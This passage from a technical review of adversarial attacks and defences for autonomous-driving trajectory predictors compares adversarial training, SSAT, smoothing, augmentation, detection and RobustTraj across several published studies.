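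A weak search for ADE attacks could also have put the ADE-trained model at a disadvantage. Schumann and colleagues found an example of such a search when they attacked an undefended Trajectron++ in their 2025 study of left turns. When they required the car's later path to stay close to the original, the attack that maximised ADE produced an ADE of 0.25 m, while the one that maximised FDE produced an ADE of 0.58 m. A perfect search for the highest ADE would have reached at least 0.58 m. The largest shift in the ADE attack averaged only 0.15 m, although 0.9 m was allowed.

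Training on poorly chosen paths can leave a model less robust. Cao and colleagues trained a small version of AgentFormer, whose random draws during forecasting interfered with the gradients that PGD follows. Replacing the random draws with a fixed value during the attack lowered the hardened model's ADE under a 1 m attack from 9.20 m to 4.35 m. LaneGCN doesn't have this problem, but the example shows that the quality of the search in training can matter more than any of the gaps in the matrix.

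### Attacks in one direction and unrepeated runs

The lateral attack pushes forecasts only to the right, and the longitudinal attack pushes them only forward. The 2022 version describes the longitudinal attack as "forward or backward", but forward-only seems more likely to be correct because the longitudinal error that Jiao and colleagues list for Trajectron++, 3.79 m, is Zhang's result for the forward attack. Zhang's backward attack produced an error of 4.48 m.

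Neither version reports separate results for leftward or backward attacks, although backward attacks may well be more damaging. Zhang and colleagues tested ten combinations of predictor and dataset, and in nine of them the backward error under attack was larger than the forward error. In all ten, forecasts lagged behind the true position on average before any attack.

Training against attacks in only one direction also creates a possible shortcut. A model trained only on forward attacks could reduce its forward error by forecasting every car slightly further back, without becoming any less sensitive to the attack. This might barely change the clean ADE. As a rough illustration, suppose that clean errors along the road follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with an average size of 1.32 m. Moving every forecast back by 1 m would increase that average by only about 0.23 m but reduce the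 forward error under attack by 1 m.

The ADE column is some evidence that the longitudinally trained model did more than shift its forecasts backward. An ADE attacker can also push forecasts backward, so a model that had only made this shift should do badly, but this model has the lowest ADE of the four. Testing it against a backward attack, or reporting its average signed error on clean data, would check this more directly.

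Jiao and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. If each error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the gaps of 1.37 m and 1.02 m would be very unlikely to arise by chance, while the lead of 0.43 m and the gap of 0.24 m easily could. The real variation is unknown, but the two figures for the undefended model's longitudinal error differ by 0.26 m, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a metre deserve little weight.

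### The L1 and FDE tests

In the supplement, Jiao and colleagues attacked the same three hardened models with two more targets, FDE and L1, again on Argoverse 1, and relaxed the limit on waypoint shifts from 1 m to 1.5 m. The L1 attack maximises the sum of the absolute errors in both coordinates over all future waypoints:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(|x_i-\hat{x}_i|+|y_i-\hat{y}_i|\big).$$

The paper describes the L1 test as an attack with a different norm, but the norm here measures the error in the forecast. In the image experiments by Kang and colleagues, which the paper cites as motivation, the norm limits the change to the input. The L1 test therefore doesn't measure transfer between input norms.

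The L1 target is also close to ADE. If a forecast is wrong by 3 m in one coordinate and 1 m in the other, the L1 error is 4 m and the straight-line distance, which ADE averages, is about 3.2 m. The L1 error is always between 1 and √2 times the distance. Under the same limits, the path with the highest L1 error therefore causes at least 71% of the highest possible ADE.

Attacks on final displacement error (FDE) can also resemble attacks on average displacement error (ADE). When Schumann and colleagues let the attacker shift waypoints without limits on acceleration or curvature, attacks on ADE raised the undefended model's ADE to 4.05 m, and attacks on FDE raised it to 3.98 m. The two differed more under other constraints.

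Jiao and colleagues show the errors from both tests in bar charts without printing the numbers. They state that SSAT did better than Standard AT and the undefended model, whichever attack it had trained on. Even exact errors for Standard AT wouldn't show how much robustness a model loses by training on a different attack from the one it faces, because nobody trained a model on L1 or FDE attacks for comparison. The tests also change the target and the limits together, so if Standard AT lost much of its benefit, the wider limits could be responsible. The nominal PGD budget was also twice that of the ADE attack.

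### Input norms in trajectory studies

No trajectory study seems to have trained a predictor under one input norm and tested it under another. Cao and colleagues define their attack for any norm but use only L∞ in their experiments, with limits of 0.5 m and 1 m. *TrajPAC* (2023), which verifies the robustness of pedestrian predictors, also uses L∞ because it is the most common choice in verification. Zhang's attack and the 2025 attacks by Schumann and colleagues limit how far each waypoint may move, so the attacker can move all of them at once, as under L∞.

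This leaves the predictions of the linear forecasting example untested on real predictors. The usual limit keeps a car in its lane. An L1 or L2 budget shared between waypoints has no such obvious meaning on the road, and shifting a single waypoint far would usually require impossible acceleration. But a tracking error could displace one waypoint without any car driving that path, so testing these predictions has some practical relevance.

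### Other evidence and replications

Cao's experiments with the small AgentFormer partly test transfer between targets. The team trained one model on attacks that maximise prediction error, one on a "latent" attack and one on a "context" attack. The latent attack maximises the change in the distribution the predictor samples from, and the context attack does the same for the predictor's internal representation of the past. The table shows each model's ADE when the attacker maximises prediction error.

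| Target of the training attack | 0.5 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | 6.86 m | 11.53 m |
| Latent distribution | 4.10 m | 4.71 m |
| Internal representation | 3.94 m | 4.78 m |
| Prediction error | 3.88 m | 4.35 m |

The gaps are between 0.06 m and 0.43 m, which is small compared with the total reduction in error, so transfer between targets can work well. But these targets are closely related, because a large change in the predictor's internal representation usually changes the forecast too. Lateral and longitudinal errors can vary much more independently, so this result doesn't conflict with the 1.37 m gap.

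The result on seen attacks has better independent support. In Cao's tests of three predictors at two limits, plain adversarial training reduced ADE under attack by 20% to 27%. Jiao and colleagues found a 27% reduction for the ADE-trained LaneGCN. The other adversarial training experiment from 2022, by Cao and colleagues in *AdvDO*, changes the physical constraints on the attack instead of its target.

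Apparently, no one had replicated the asymmetry between lateral and longitudinal training as of 2026. In their smoothing study from that year, Schumann and colleagues still describe research on countermeasures for trajectory predictors as very limited. Attacks already exist for more targets. Li and colleagues define separate ones for left, right, forward and backward errors, as well as for ADE and FDE, so researchers could use them to train and test on more combinations of targets.

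The matrix by Jiao and colleagues covers one network on one dataset, so a replication would need several of each. In the STEP benchmark, Schumann and colleagues found that three predictors, FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer, lost less accuracy under attack when trained on the large and varied Argoverse 2 dataset than when trained only on German roundabouts. ADAPT didn't fit this pattern, which suggests that network design matters too. Either the training data or the network design could change how robustness transfers between targets.

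## Training defences meant to carry over to unseen attacks

Standard adversarial training corrects a predictor only for how many metres its final forecast was off. The training signal doesn't show whether the model misclassified a car going straight as one changing lanes. Jiao and colleagues designed SSAT (semi-supervised semantics-guided adversarial training) to correct both kinds of error. They expected a model that can identify what a driver is doing to better withstand attacks missing from its training.

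### How SSAT works

SSAT adds an autoencoder after the part of LaneGCN that extracts features from the scene. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses its input into a short "latent code", and a decoder, which must work from that code alone. In the version that Jiao and colleagues describe, the encoder compresses 128 features into ten numbers, and the decoder turns those ten into the forecast path. The code has three parts:

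- Three numbers represent the driver's lateral intention: going forward, turning or changing lanes to the left, or doing so to the right.
- One number represents the time headway, which is how long after the vehicle in front this car passes the same point. The team preferred it to speed because a driver's headway is fairly stable, while speed changes constantly.
- The remaining numbers, apparently six, carry everything else.

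Each part has to follow a chosen distribution. The intention falls into one of three categories, the remainder follows a normal distribution, and the headway follows a log-normal one, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. Jiao and colleagues fitted the log-normal distribution to Argoverse traffic and got a location of 0.0682 and a scale of 0.647, which gives a median headway of about 1.07 seconds.

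Three small networks called discriminators enforce these distributions. Each one learns to distinguish real samples of its distribution from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to produce output that the discriminator can't distinguish from real samples. The "adversarial" in "adversarial autoencoder" refers to this competition, not to attacks on a car's path.

Matching a distribution doesn't ensure that the headway number is right for a particular car, so SSAT also uses labels where the recordings provide them. The true headway is available only if the car is visibly following another, and the team labelled intentions only where they were clear over a long enough time. Write *z* for the code that the encoder computes from the attacked path and *g* for the labels from the unaltered scene. The label loss is then

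$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{semi}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} g_{\text{lat},k}\log z_{\text{lat},k} + (g_{\text{lon}}-z_{\text{lon}})^2 .$$

The first term penalises a wrong intention and the second a wrong headway. One training step runs as follows:

1. PGD alters one car's past path, as in Standard AT.
2. The predictor computes a latent code and a forecast from the altered path.
3. If the forecast error is below a threshold, the program skips the scene.
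4. Otherwise it updates the network using the forecast error, the discriminators' losses and the label loss. If the attack has changed the most likely intention, for example from going forward to turning left, the label loss gets extra weight.

The extra weight is there to get the manoeuvre right before reducing the remaining error in metres.

### Does the robustness carry over?

Jiao and colleagues trained SSAT on each of their three attack targets, with and without labels. The table shows the errors on Argoverse 1, with cross-attack gaps in brackets. Each gap is relative to the same version of SSAT trained on that column's attack.

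| Version | Trained on | ADE attack | Lateral attack | Longitudinal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT | ADE attack | **3.24 m** | 0.73 m (+0.14) | 1.45 m (+0.15) |
| SSAT | Lateral attack | 4.02 m (+0.78) | **0.59 m** | 2.52 m (+1.22) |
| SSAT | Longitudinal attack | 3.28 m (+0.04) | 0.52 m (−0.07) | **1.30 m** |
| Without labels | ADE attack | **3.48 m** | 0.74 m (+0.05) | 1.49 m (0.00) |
| Without labels | Lateral attack | 4.11 m (+0.63) | **0.69 m** | 2.54 m (+1.05) |
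| Without labels | Longitudinal attack | 3.40 m (−0.08) | 0.61 m (−0.08) | **1.49 m** |

The clearest success is ADE training. Under the longitudinal attack, SSAT's error is 1.45 m, compared with 2.66 m for Standard AT, and the gap falls from 1.02 m to 0.15 m. Chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain such a large change.

The results for lateral training are less encouraging. The longitudinal error is 2.52 m with SSAT, compared with 3.01 m with Standard AT, but the gap to the longitudinal specialist shrinks only from 1.37 m to 1.22 m because the specialist improved too. Under the ADE attack, the laterally trained model's gap grew from 0.52 m to 0.78 m. SSAT achieved its lower longitudinal error despite a slightly worse starting point, 3.78 m before adversarial training compared with 3.59 m for Standard AT. Lateral training therefore reduced the longitudinal error by 33%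 with SSAT and by 16% with Standard AT.

Lateral training is also the harder test of transfer. Longitudinal attacks are only partly new to an ADE-trained model, because an ADE attacker pushes the forecast forward whenever that causes the most error, while a lateral attacker never aims for forward error. With Standard AT, the longitudinally trained model beat the ADE-trained one even under the ADE attack, but with SSAT the ADE-trained model leads by 0.04 m. SSAT therefore seems to have made ADE training work properly, more than it taught the model to resist errors the training attacker never aimed for.

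A developer could get much of this benefit by choosing a better training target. Standard AT on longitudinal attacks comes within 0.2 m of SSAT on ADE attacks in all three columns.

### Why separating the directions may not help

Jiao and colleagues give three reasons to expect their defence to carry over to unseen attacks. The latent code separates an attack's effects into independent patterns, so an attack on longitudinal error should leave the lateral intention stable. The labels provide a training signal with a clear meaning for driving. The narrow code also filters out rapid fluctuations in the input.

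The first reason could also be a reason to expect poor transfer. In the linear forecasting example, lateral training protected the longitudinal forecast only to the extent that the two directions shared weights. If the latent code separates them completely, there is no reason to expect training on lateral attacks to improve the longitudinal part. This is consistent with both the 1.22 m gap and the small gap after ADE training, which trains both parts.

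Headway also describes longitudinal movement incompletely. A car with a headway of one second could be 5 m behind the next vehicle at 5 m/s or 20 m behind it at 20 m/s, and over three seconds the faster car travels 45 m further. The information about speed must therefore be elsewhere in the code, probably in the unlabelled remainder.

Results for the version without labels suggest that the labels contribute little to transfer. After ADE training, that version's longitudinal error is 1.49 m, so the autoencoder and its distributions account for 1.17 m of SSAT's 1.21 m advantage over Standard AT, and the labels for 0.04 m. After lateral training, the labels reduce the error by only 0.02 m. In each of the three training conditions, they reduce the error more under the attack used in training (by 0.10 m to 0.24 m) than under either of the others (by 0.01 m to 0.12 m). Most of these differences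 are small enough to be noise, but they are no evidence that labels help particularly with unseen attacks. The labels may contribute little because Jiao and colleagues set the learning rate for the label loss at only a fiftieth of that for the forecast loss.

Both longitudinal gaps are smaller without labels, but only because the specialist without labels is worse, at 1.49 m instead of 1.30 m. The smaller gaps are therefore not evidence that labels are harmful.

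Without labels, training doesn't tie the three categories to left, right and forward, or the log-normal number to headway. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on the driving concepts that gave SSAT its name. It could come from the distributions, the compression to ten numbers, or the extra layers. Training an encoder and decoder of the same size without discriminators would distinguish between these explanations, but Jiao and colleagues report no such test.

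Adding the autoencoder does not by itself protect the predictor. Before adversarial training, the network with the autoencoder had an error of 5.16 m under the ADE attack, compared with 5.17 m for plain LaneGCN. By contrast, Schumann and colleagues judged that, without any adversarial training, the ADAPT predictor was innately more robust than its competitors in the STEP benchmark.

On Apolloscape, SSAT's longitudinal error averaged 1.26 m over the three training targets, compared with 3.05 m for Standard AT. Transfer from lateral training may have been better there than on Argoverse 1, where the laterally trained model's error was 2.52 m. If its error had been the same on Apolloscape, the other two models would have had to average 0.63 m. Only the separate errors for the three models could confirm that transfer was better. Jiao and colleagues report that SSAT improves on the original model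 by 32% to 73%, but their figures for ADE attacks on Apolloscape, 3.93 m and 2.90 m, give an improvement of 26%.

### The clean cost, and MixUp

SSAT makes forecasts of ordinary traffic less accurate. On clean Argoverse 1 data, Jiao and colleagues report an ADE of 1.43 m for the original model, 1.65 m for SSAT after lateral or longitudinal training, and 1.85 m after ADE training. The miss rate rises from 53% to 62–64%. The proportional increase in ADE is larger on Argoverse 2, where the average on clean data rises from 0.79 m to 1.20 m.

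The true loss of clean accuracy on Argoverse 1 may be somewhat larger. The team mentions that the autoencoder slightly reduces clean accuracy even before adversarial training. The 1.43 m given for the "original model" might already include that reduction, unlike the 1.32 m given elsewhere, because the lateral and longitudinal errors listed for the same model match those of the network with the autoencoder. Most of the loss still comes from adversarial training in general, since the average clean ADE is 1.67 m for Standard AT and 1.75 m for SSAT.

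To recover some accuracy, Jiao and colleagues mixed clean scenes into adversarial training using MixUp, which in its original form trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples. With ADE training, this lowered the clean ADE from 1.85 m to 1.62 m, recovering a little over half of the lost accuracy. It made almost no difference with lateral training (1.65 m to 1.64 m) or longitudinal training (1.65 m to 1.67 m).

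MixUp also reduces robustness somewhat. Adding it to SSAT raised average error on Argoverse 1 from 3.51 m to 3.73 m under the ADE attack and from 1.76 m to 2.13 m under the longitudinal attack. SSAT with MixUp still has slightly lower error than Standard AT under these two attacks and about the same clean error, but its error is slightly higher under lateral attacks. Only averages are available for MixUp under attack, so it isn't clear whether the lost robustness was mainly against seen or unseen attacks.

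### Data augmentation and smoothing

Some defences don't train on any computed attack, so every attack target is unseen. Data augmentation adds altered paths to the training data without searching for the most harmful ones. Trajectory smoothing averages out sudden changes in a path before the predictor uses it, in both training and testing ("train-time") or only in testing ("test-time"). Jiao and colleagues compared augmentation and smoothing with adversarial training. The figures below are for Argoverse 1, and the last three rows are averages over the three training targets.

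| Defence | ADE attack | Lateral attack | Longitudinal attack | Clean ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 m | 1.66 m | 3.78 m | 1.43 m |
| Train-time smoothing | 4.67 m | 1.45 m | 3.23 m | 1.50 m |
| Test-time smoothing | 4.32 m | 0.75 m | 3.54 m | 1.68 m |
| Random augmentation | 4.62 m | 1.09 m | 3.24 m | 1.54 m |
| Generated augmentation | 4.53 m | 0.74 m | 2.73 m | 2.50 m |
| Standard AT | 3.79 m | 0.67 m | 2.44 m | 1.67 m |
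| SSAT | 3.51 m | 0.61 m | 1.76 m | 1.75 m |
| SSAT with MixUp | 3.73 m | 0.72 m | 2.13 m | 1.64 m |

A defence that isn't trained on a particular attack can still protect unevenly. Test-time smoothing reduced the lateral error by 55% but the longitudinal error by only 6%. Random augmentation, which shifts waypoints at random within the attack's limits, raised the longitudinal error on Argoverse 2 from 3.17 m to 4.24 m. Generated augmentation, which creates new paths by adding noise to the latent code of real ones, gave good lateral protection, but its error of 2.50 m on clean data makes it hard to recommend.

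Cao and colleagues object that smoothing and augmentation are less effective against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and plans around it. For smoothing, the linear forecaster shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a smoother replaces each waypoint with the average of that waypoint and the four before it, and the fragile rule then extends the last two smoothed waypoints. An attacker who ignores the smoother shifts the last waypoint forward by 1 m and the one before it back by 1 m. This moved the unsmoothed forecast by 61 m, but it moves the smoothed one by only 6 m. An attacker who accounts for the smoother would instead shift the sixth-last waypoint back by 1 m and the last five forward by 1 m, which moves the smoothed forecast by 13 m. Smoothing still helps a great deal, but a test using only the first attack would miss more than half of the error an attacker can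 still cause.

The example also shows why smoothing reduces accuracy on clean data. The smoothed position lags two steps behind the car, so the forecast for a car at 10 m/s falls 2 m short. Retraining the rule on smoothed paths would correct the lag, which may be why train-time smoothing reduced clean accuracy less than test-time smoothing in the comparison above.

Zhang and colleagues, who first proposed these defences for trajectory predictors, allowed for an adaptive attacker. They chose a smoother that PGD can compute gradients through and let the attacker use it. On Apolloscape, combining random augmentation with train-time smoothing reduced error under attack by about a quarter but raised clean error by 11%. In their example of a falsely predicted lane change, this combination halved the resulting braking to 6 m/s². Smoothing every path at test time reduced error under attack by 13%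 but raised clean error by 28%.

The defences still helped when Cao and colleagues retested them with 20 steps of PGD. For AgentFormer with a 0.5 m limit, augmentation and train-time smoothing together reduced ADE under attack by 19%, from 5.09 m to 4.14 m, while plain adversarial training reduced it to 3.81 m. With a 1 m limit, the combination did slightly better than plain adversarial training, at 6.62 m compared with 6.81 m. The objection is a good reason to distrust tests with a naive attacker, but both teams' results suggest that these defences keep a modest benefit. Jiao and colleagues don't specify whether their attacks accounted for the smoothing, so the large lateral gain in the table may be overstated.

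Smoothing every path raises the error on normal ones, so Zhang and colleagues also tried smoothing only suspicious paths. Their detector flags a path if its acceleration varies too much. It caught 88% of attacked paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. Smoothing just the flagged paths at test time raised the error on normal paths by only 6% and lowered the error under attack by 12%, almost as much as smoothing every path did.

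Jiao and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work, using the original model until a detector flags the input and then switching to the hardened one. Combining Zhang's detection rates with the Argoverse 1 errors in the table gives a rough estimate of 1.52 m ADE on clean inputs and 3.71 m under attack, both slightly better than MixUp. However, the detection rates come from a different dataset, and the estimate assumes that an attacker doesn't try to evade the detector.

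### Newer defences

No trajectory defence published since 2024 appears to include a test like Jiao's. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists only adversarial training with augmentation, SSAT and a defence based on causal inference. Several other ideas could plausibly help against unseen attacks, but there is little evidence for them.

One idea is to penalise changes inside the network. In 2022, Cao and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that measures how far an attack moves the predictor's internal representation of the past:

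$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \lVert h(X+\delta) - h(X)\rVert_2 .$$

This term resembles the variation penalty that Dai and colleagues derived from their bound for unforeseen attacks, except that δ is the perturbation that most increases the forecast error, not the one that moves the representation furthest. On the small AgentFormer with a 0.5 m limit, it lowered ADE only from 3.88 m to 3.76 m under attack, but from 2.61 m to 2.29 m on clean data. The attacker had the same target in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the term helps against unseen attacks, as the variation penalty did for image classifiers.

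Causal methods try to make the predictor ignore information that shouldn't affect the forecast. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to infer which road users influence one another, and limits the predictor's attention accordingly. This is meant to protect against changes in the behaviour of irrelevant vehicles. It is less likely to stop the attacks in Jiao's study, which alter the past path of the car whose future the model is forecasting. *CaDeT* (2024) separates features with a stable causal relation to the correct forecast from features that vary between situations, and predicts from the stable ones. That could make a predictor more robust in general, but a car's recent positions are a cause of its future path, so an attacker can alter stable features too.

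Detection has had a more direct test. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attacker places objects such as pieces of cardboard near a parked car. These distort the victim's laser scans, so the predictor receives wrong positions and headings for the parked car and may forecast that it will pull out. In 40% of 400 simulated attacks, the forecast path crossed the victim's planned path. The researchers noticed that the parked car's apparent heading often jumped, sometimes by half a turn between frames. Their detector compares each change with the largest that a real car could make:

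$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w},$$

where *v* is the car's speed, Δ*t* the time between frames, θ the steering angle and *L*<sub>w</sub> the distance between the axles. With their values of 1 radian and 2.5 m, a car moving at 1 m/s can turn by about 18 degrees in half a second. If at least two changes exceed the maximum, the detector replaces the suspicious readings with ones computed from the car's earlier motion.

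| Defence | False collisions forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Adversarial training of Trajectron++ for ten more epochs | 35% |
| Heading detector | 25% |
| Random dropout in the perception network, five runs | 18% |

Adversarial training helped least, even though training and testing used the same attack, and it raised the clean FDE slightly, from 2.18 m to 2.22 m. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, helped most but requires several runs of the perception model for every forecast. The heading detector flagged 44.5% of the attacked scenes. It takes little compute and doesn't depend on which forecast error the attacker wants, but it relies on jumps in heading, so an attacker who keeps to drivable changes of direction could evade it.

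Purification, a defence from image classification, also avoids choosing an attack in advance. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data. *NADD* (2026) explains that the defence adds enough noise to an input to drown out any adversarial perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The classifier needs no retraining. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) presents purification as a defence against unseen attacks and describes adversarial training as "almost incapable of defense" against them. That description is too strong for trajectory predictors, since Standard AT on longitudinal attacks carried over well to lateral ones.

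Purification must add enough noise to remove the whole perturbation, but too much may make the model reconstruct an image of something else. Nobody seems to have published a version for vehicle trajectories, where the right amount could be especially hard to choose. A sideways shift of 1 m may be an attack or the start of a real lane change, and noise strong enough to hide one would probably hide the other.

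## Experiments that change the attack's constraints or its search method

Jiao's matrix varies the attacker's target and keeps the permitted changes to the path roughly the same. Two other studies from 2022, both led by Yulong Cao, come closest to doing the reverse. One trains a predictor against attacks with different physical limits, and the other shows how much the quality of the search during training matters. Later papers made attacks more realistic or changed how they search, but didn't test adversarially trained predictors.

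### Attacks that a car could drive

The search attack by Zhang and colleagues takes its limits on speed and acceleration from the spread of values in the dataset. Cao and colleagues objected to this approach and developed AdvDO (Adversarial Dynamic Optimization) in response. They point out that nuScenes contains apparent accelerations above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. Limits derived from such data can allow paths that no car could drive.

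Instead of shifting waypoints, AdvDO changes the car's acceleration *a* and the curvature κ of its path (one divided by the turning radius). A kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, converts these into positions. If *v* is the speed, θ the heading and Δ*t* the length of one step, the car's speed, heading and position change in that step by

$$\Delta v=a\,\Delta t,\qquad \Delta\theta=\kappa v\,\Delta t,$$

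$$(\Delta x,\,\Delta y)=v\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta,\,\sin\theta).$$

In this model, a change at one moment carries over into later positions. For example, an extra 1 m/s² for half a second puts the car half a metre further ahead one second later. An attack on waypoints can instead move one waypoint and leave the rest in place.

The nuScenes recordings give positions only twice a second, which is too sparse to estimate acceleration reliably. AdvDO therefore first reconstructs a denser path by joining the recorded positions with straight lines, then adjusting acceleration and curvature until a drivable path passes through those positions. Next, 30 steps of PGD change these controls to increase the forecast error. Penalties discourage the attacker from coming close to other vehicles, straying more than about 1 m from the original path or exceeding the limits on the controls.

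One version of the attack fixes the car's state at the start of the observed path and raised AgentFormer's ADE to 3.39 m. The other fixes the car's state at the moment of the forecast and raised the ADE to only 2.23 m, so much of the damage depends on changing the car's position or motion at that moment. The training experiment uses the stronger version. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 attacked paths and on average judged only 2.2 of them to break traffic rules.

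### Training on the search attack and on AdvDO

Cao and colleagues trained one AgentFormer on the search attack and another on AdvDO, then tested both models on both attacks. The table also gives the models' miss rates on clean data.

| Trained on | ADE, search attack | ADE, AdvDO | Miss rate, clean | Miss rate, search attack | Miss rate, AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.34 m | 3.39 m | 28.2% | 34.3% | 44.0% |
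| Search attack | 2.72 m | 2.81 m | 37.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| AdvDO | 2.42 m | 2.54 m | 35.1% | 36.8% | 36.4% |

The AdvDO-trained model outperforms the search-trained model under both attacks. Under AdvDO, the search-trained model has a cross-attack gap of 0.27 m. Under the search attack, the AdvDO-trained model has a gap of −0.30 m, so it beats the model trained on that attack.

Under the search attack, both hardened models do worse than the model with no defence. The search-trained model's error is 0.38 m higher than the undefended model's even though it trained on this attack, so a failure to generalise can't explain its result.

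The miss rates suggest that search training made the model less accurate on ordinary traffic. Training raised the clean miss rate by 9.6 percentage points, while the search attack raises the undefended model's miss rate by 6.1 points. Even if training had removed the attack's entire effect, the hardened model would still have missed more often than the undefended model does under attack.

When damage is measured as the increase over each model's own clean miss rate, training against either attack also protected well against the other. Training against the search attack removed about 52% of the damage from that attack and 72% of the damage from AdvDO. Training against AdvDO removed 72% of the damage from the search attack and 92% of the damage from AdvDO.

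Search training does less well on the off-road rate, the share of forecasts that leave the driveable area. The search-trained model's rate is 10.2% on clean data, almost the same as the undefended model's 10.4% under AdvDO. The search attack raises the search-trained model's rate by 2.1 points and the undefended model's by 1.9 points, so on this measure search training gave no protection even against the attack used in training.

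Cao and colleagues report that AdvDO training increases robustness by 54%. This figure matches the 0.85 m reduction in ADE under AdvDO divided by the 1.56 m that AdvDO adds to the undefended model's error. The same formula gives a 16% decrease in robustness to the search attack.

### Why AdvDO may be the better training attack

Cao and colleagues suggest that the search attack produces unrealistic training paths, some too sharply curved for a real car to follow, so the model learns little from them about attacks that a car could carry out.

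The search attack may also be weak. Most paths that AdvDO permits should satisfy the search attack's looser limits too, so a perfect search within those limits would do at least as much damage as AdvDO. The actual attack added only 0.51 m to the undefended model's ADE, a third of what AdvDO added, so it probably fell far short of the worst case its limits allow. One likely reason is that Zhang's method shrinks the whole perturbation until every limit holds, so a violation at one waypoint weakens the attack everywhere.

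AdvDO penalises deviations beyond 1 m but doesn't forbid them, which might give it an unfair advantage over the search attack. However, its paths were closer in shape to the originals, with an average Fréchet distance (roughly the largest separation between two curves) of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the search attack. This measure largely ignores timing, so AdvDO could still have shifted positions further along the road.

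Weak attacks alone don't explain all the results. Training on them should barely reduce clean accuracy, yet the search-trained model has the higher clean miss rate. This fits better with the explanation that training on unrealistic paths reduces accuracy. In a side experiment that also fits this explanation, Cao and colleagues added paths that were pushed in random directions but still drivable to ordinary training, and AgentFormer's clean ADE fell from 1.83 m to 1.69 m. Altered paths therefore needn't reduce accuracy if a car could drive them and they weren't chosen to maximise the error.

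Training on AdvDO with a budget small enough to match the search attack's strength would help distinguish between the two explanations, but nobody seems to have done this. The existing results come from what Cao and colleagues call a preliminary experiment, which used one predictor and one dataset. Differences of about 0.3 m could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

### Random draws that hide the attacker's gradients

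The other study by Cao and colleagues developed a training method called RobustTraj. It addresses a problem with generative predictors, which combine an encoding of the past with random numbers to produce several possible futures. AgentFormer is one of these, and so is the older Social-GAN. Such a model is scored on the best of its futures, five in this study, so the obvious attack tries to make even the best one bad:

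$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\min_{k}\;\lVert f_\theta(X+\delta,\,z_k)-Y\rVert^2,\qquad z_k \text{ random}.$$

PGD moves the waypoints in a direction set by the gradient, which depends on the random draws *z*ₖ. The best future may go straight at one step and turn at the next, when the draws are new. The gradients can then point in different directions and partly cancel, which is called gradient obfuscation. It resembles the gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh found on MNIST, where the gradient was zero rather than noisy. In training that relies on these noisy gradients, which Cao and colleagues call naive adversarial training, the model learns from weak examples.

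Their remedy, the deterministic attack, replaces the random draws with the mean μ of the distribution they come from:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\big\lVert f_\theta\big(X+\delta,\,\mu(X+\delta)\big)-Y\big\rVert^2 .$$

The predictor still makes random draws when it forecasts. Only the attacker's calculation leaves them out.

The table shows what each part of RobustTraj contributed for the small version of AgentFormer, with a budget of 1 m. From the fourth row on, each row adds one component to the row above it.

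| Training | Clean ADE | ADE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.05 m | 11.53 m |
| Naive adversarial training | 2.78 m | 9.20 m |
| Deterministic attack | 2.55 m | 4.35 m |
| + regulariser | 2.31 m | 4.28 m |
| + clean-data loss | 2.19 m | 3.83 m |
| + augmentation | 2.11 m | 3.82 m |

The tests apparently used the deterministic attack with 20 PGD steps, so the naively trained model faced a better search than the one it trained on. The gap between the naively trained model and the one trained on the deterministic attack is 4.85 m, or 1.56 m with a 0.5 m budget. Both models have the same perturbation set and budget and very similar targets, so nearly all of this gap comes from the search. Mądry's conjecture that robustness to PGD extends to other gradient-based attacks assumes that PGD gets close to the worst case, which it doesn't here.

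The number of PGD steps in training mattered much less. Training with one step gave worse results, but models trained with two or more were about equally robust. Cao and colleagues adapt the step size so that even a short search can use the whole budget. This makes their use of two steps in training and 20 in testing less of a concern, at least for this attack on this model.

### How a predictor can become robust by ignoring the past

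The remaining parts of RobustTraj mostly restore accuracy on clean data. To show why adversarial training reduces that accuracy, Cao and colleagues trained a generative model on MNIST to complete a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. The completed image depended on the quarter when the model was trained on clean quarters, but a model trained on attacked quarters ignored them and, for a given random draw, produced the same digit whichever quarter it received. Replacing the attack with random black and white specks had a similar but weaker effect.

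A predictor that barely used the observed path would be hard to attack, because altering the path would have little effect, but it would also forecast ordinary traffic badly. Naive adversarial training may reduce accuracy on unperturbed data partly because it makes predictors rely less on the observed path.

RobustTraj counters the tendency with two additions to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(X+\delta,\,Y)+\mathcal{L}(X,\,Y)+\beta\,\lVert h(X+\delta)-h(X)\rVert_2 .$$

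The middle term makes the model learn from each clean scene alongside its attacked version. The last term, the regulariser, penalises changes in the internal representation *h*. Its weight β needs to be small. When the team raised β from 0.01 to 10, with a budget of 0.5 m, predictions on clean scenes became less accurate (ADE rose from 2.19 m to 2.57 m), while accuracy under attack barely changed (ADE stayed between 3.76 m and 3.91 m).

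The augmentation uses the bicycle model to create extra training scenes. It shifts each vehicle's path in a random direction (forward, backward, left or right) without causing a collision. The augmentation lowered clean ADE from 2.19 m to 2.11 m.

### Lower sensitivity with higher error

Cao and colleagues also tested their models on Zhang's attack, which adds limits on the car's dynamics. The table compares it with the strong L∞ attack, which limits only how far each coordinate can shift. All figures are ADE for the full AgentFormer with a 1 m budget.

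| Training | Clean | Strong L∞ attack | Zhang's constrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 1.86 m | 8.57 m | 3.34 m |
| Naive adversarial training | 2.56 m | 6.81 m | 3.52 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 m | 2.86 m | 2.21 m |

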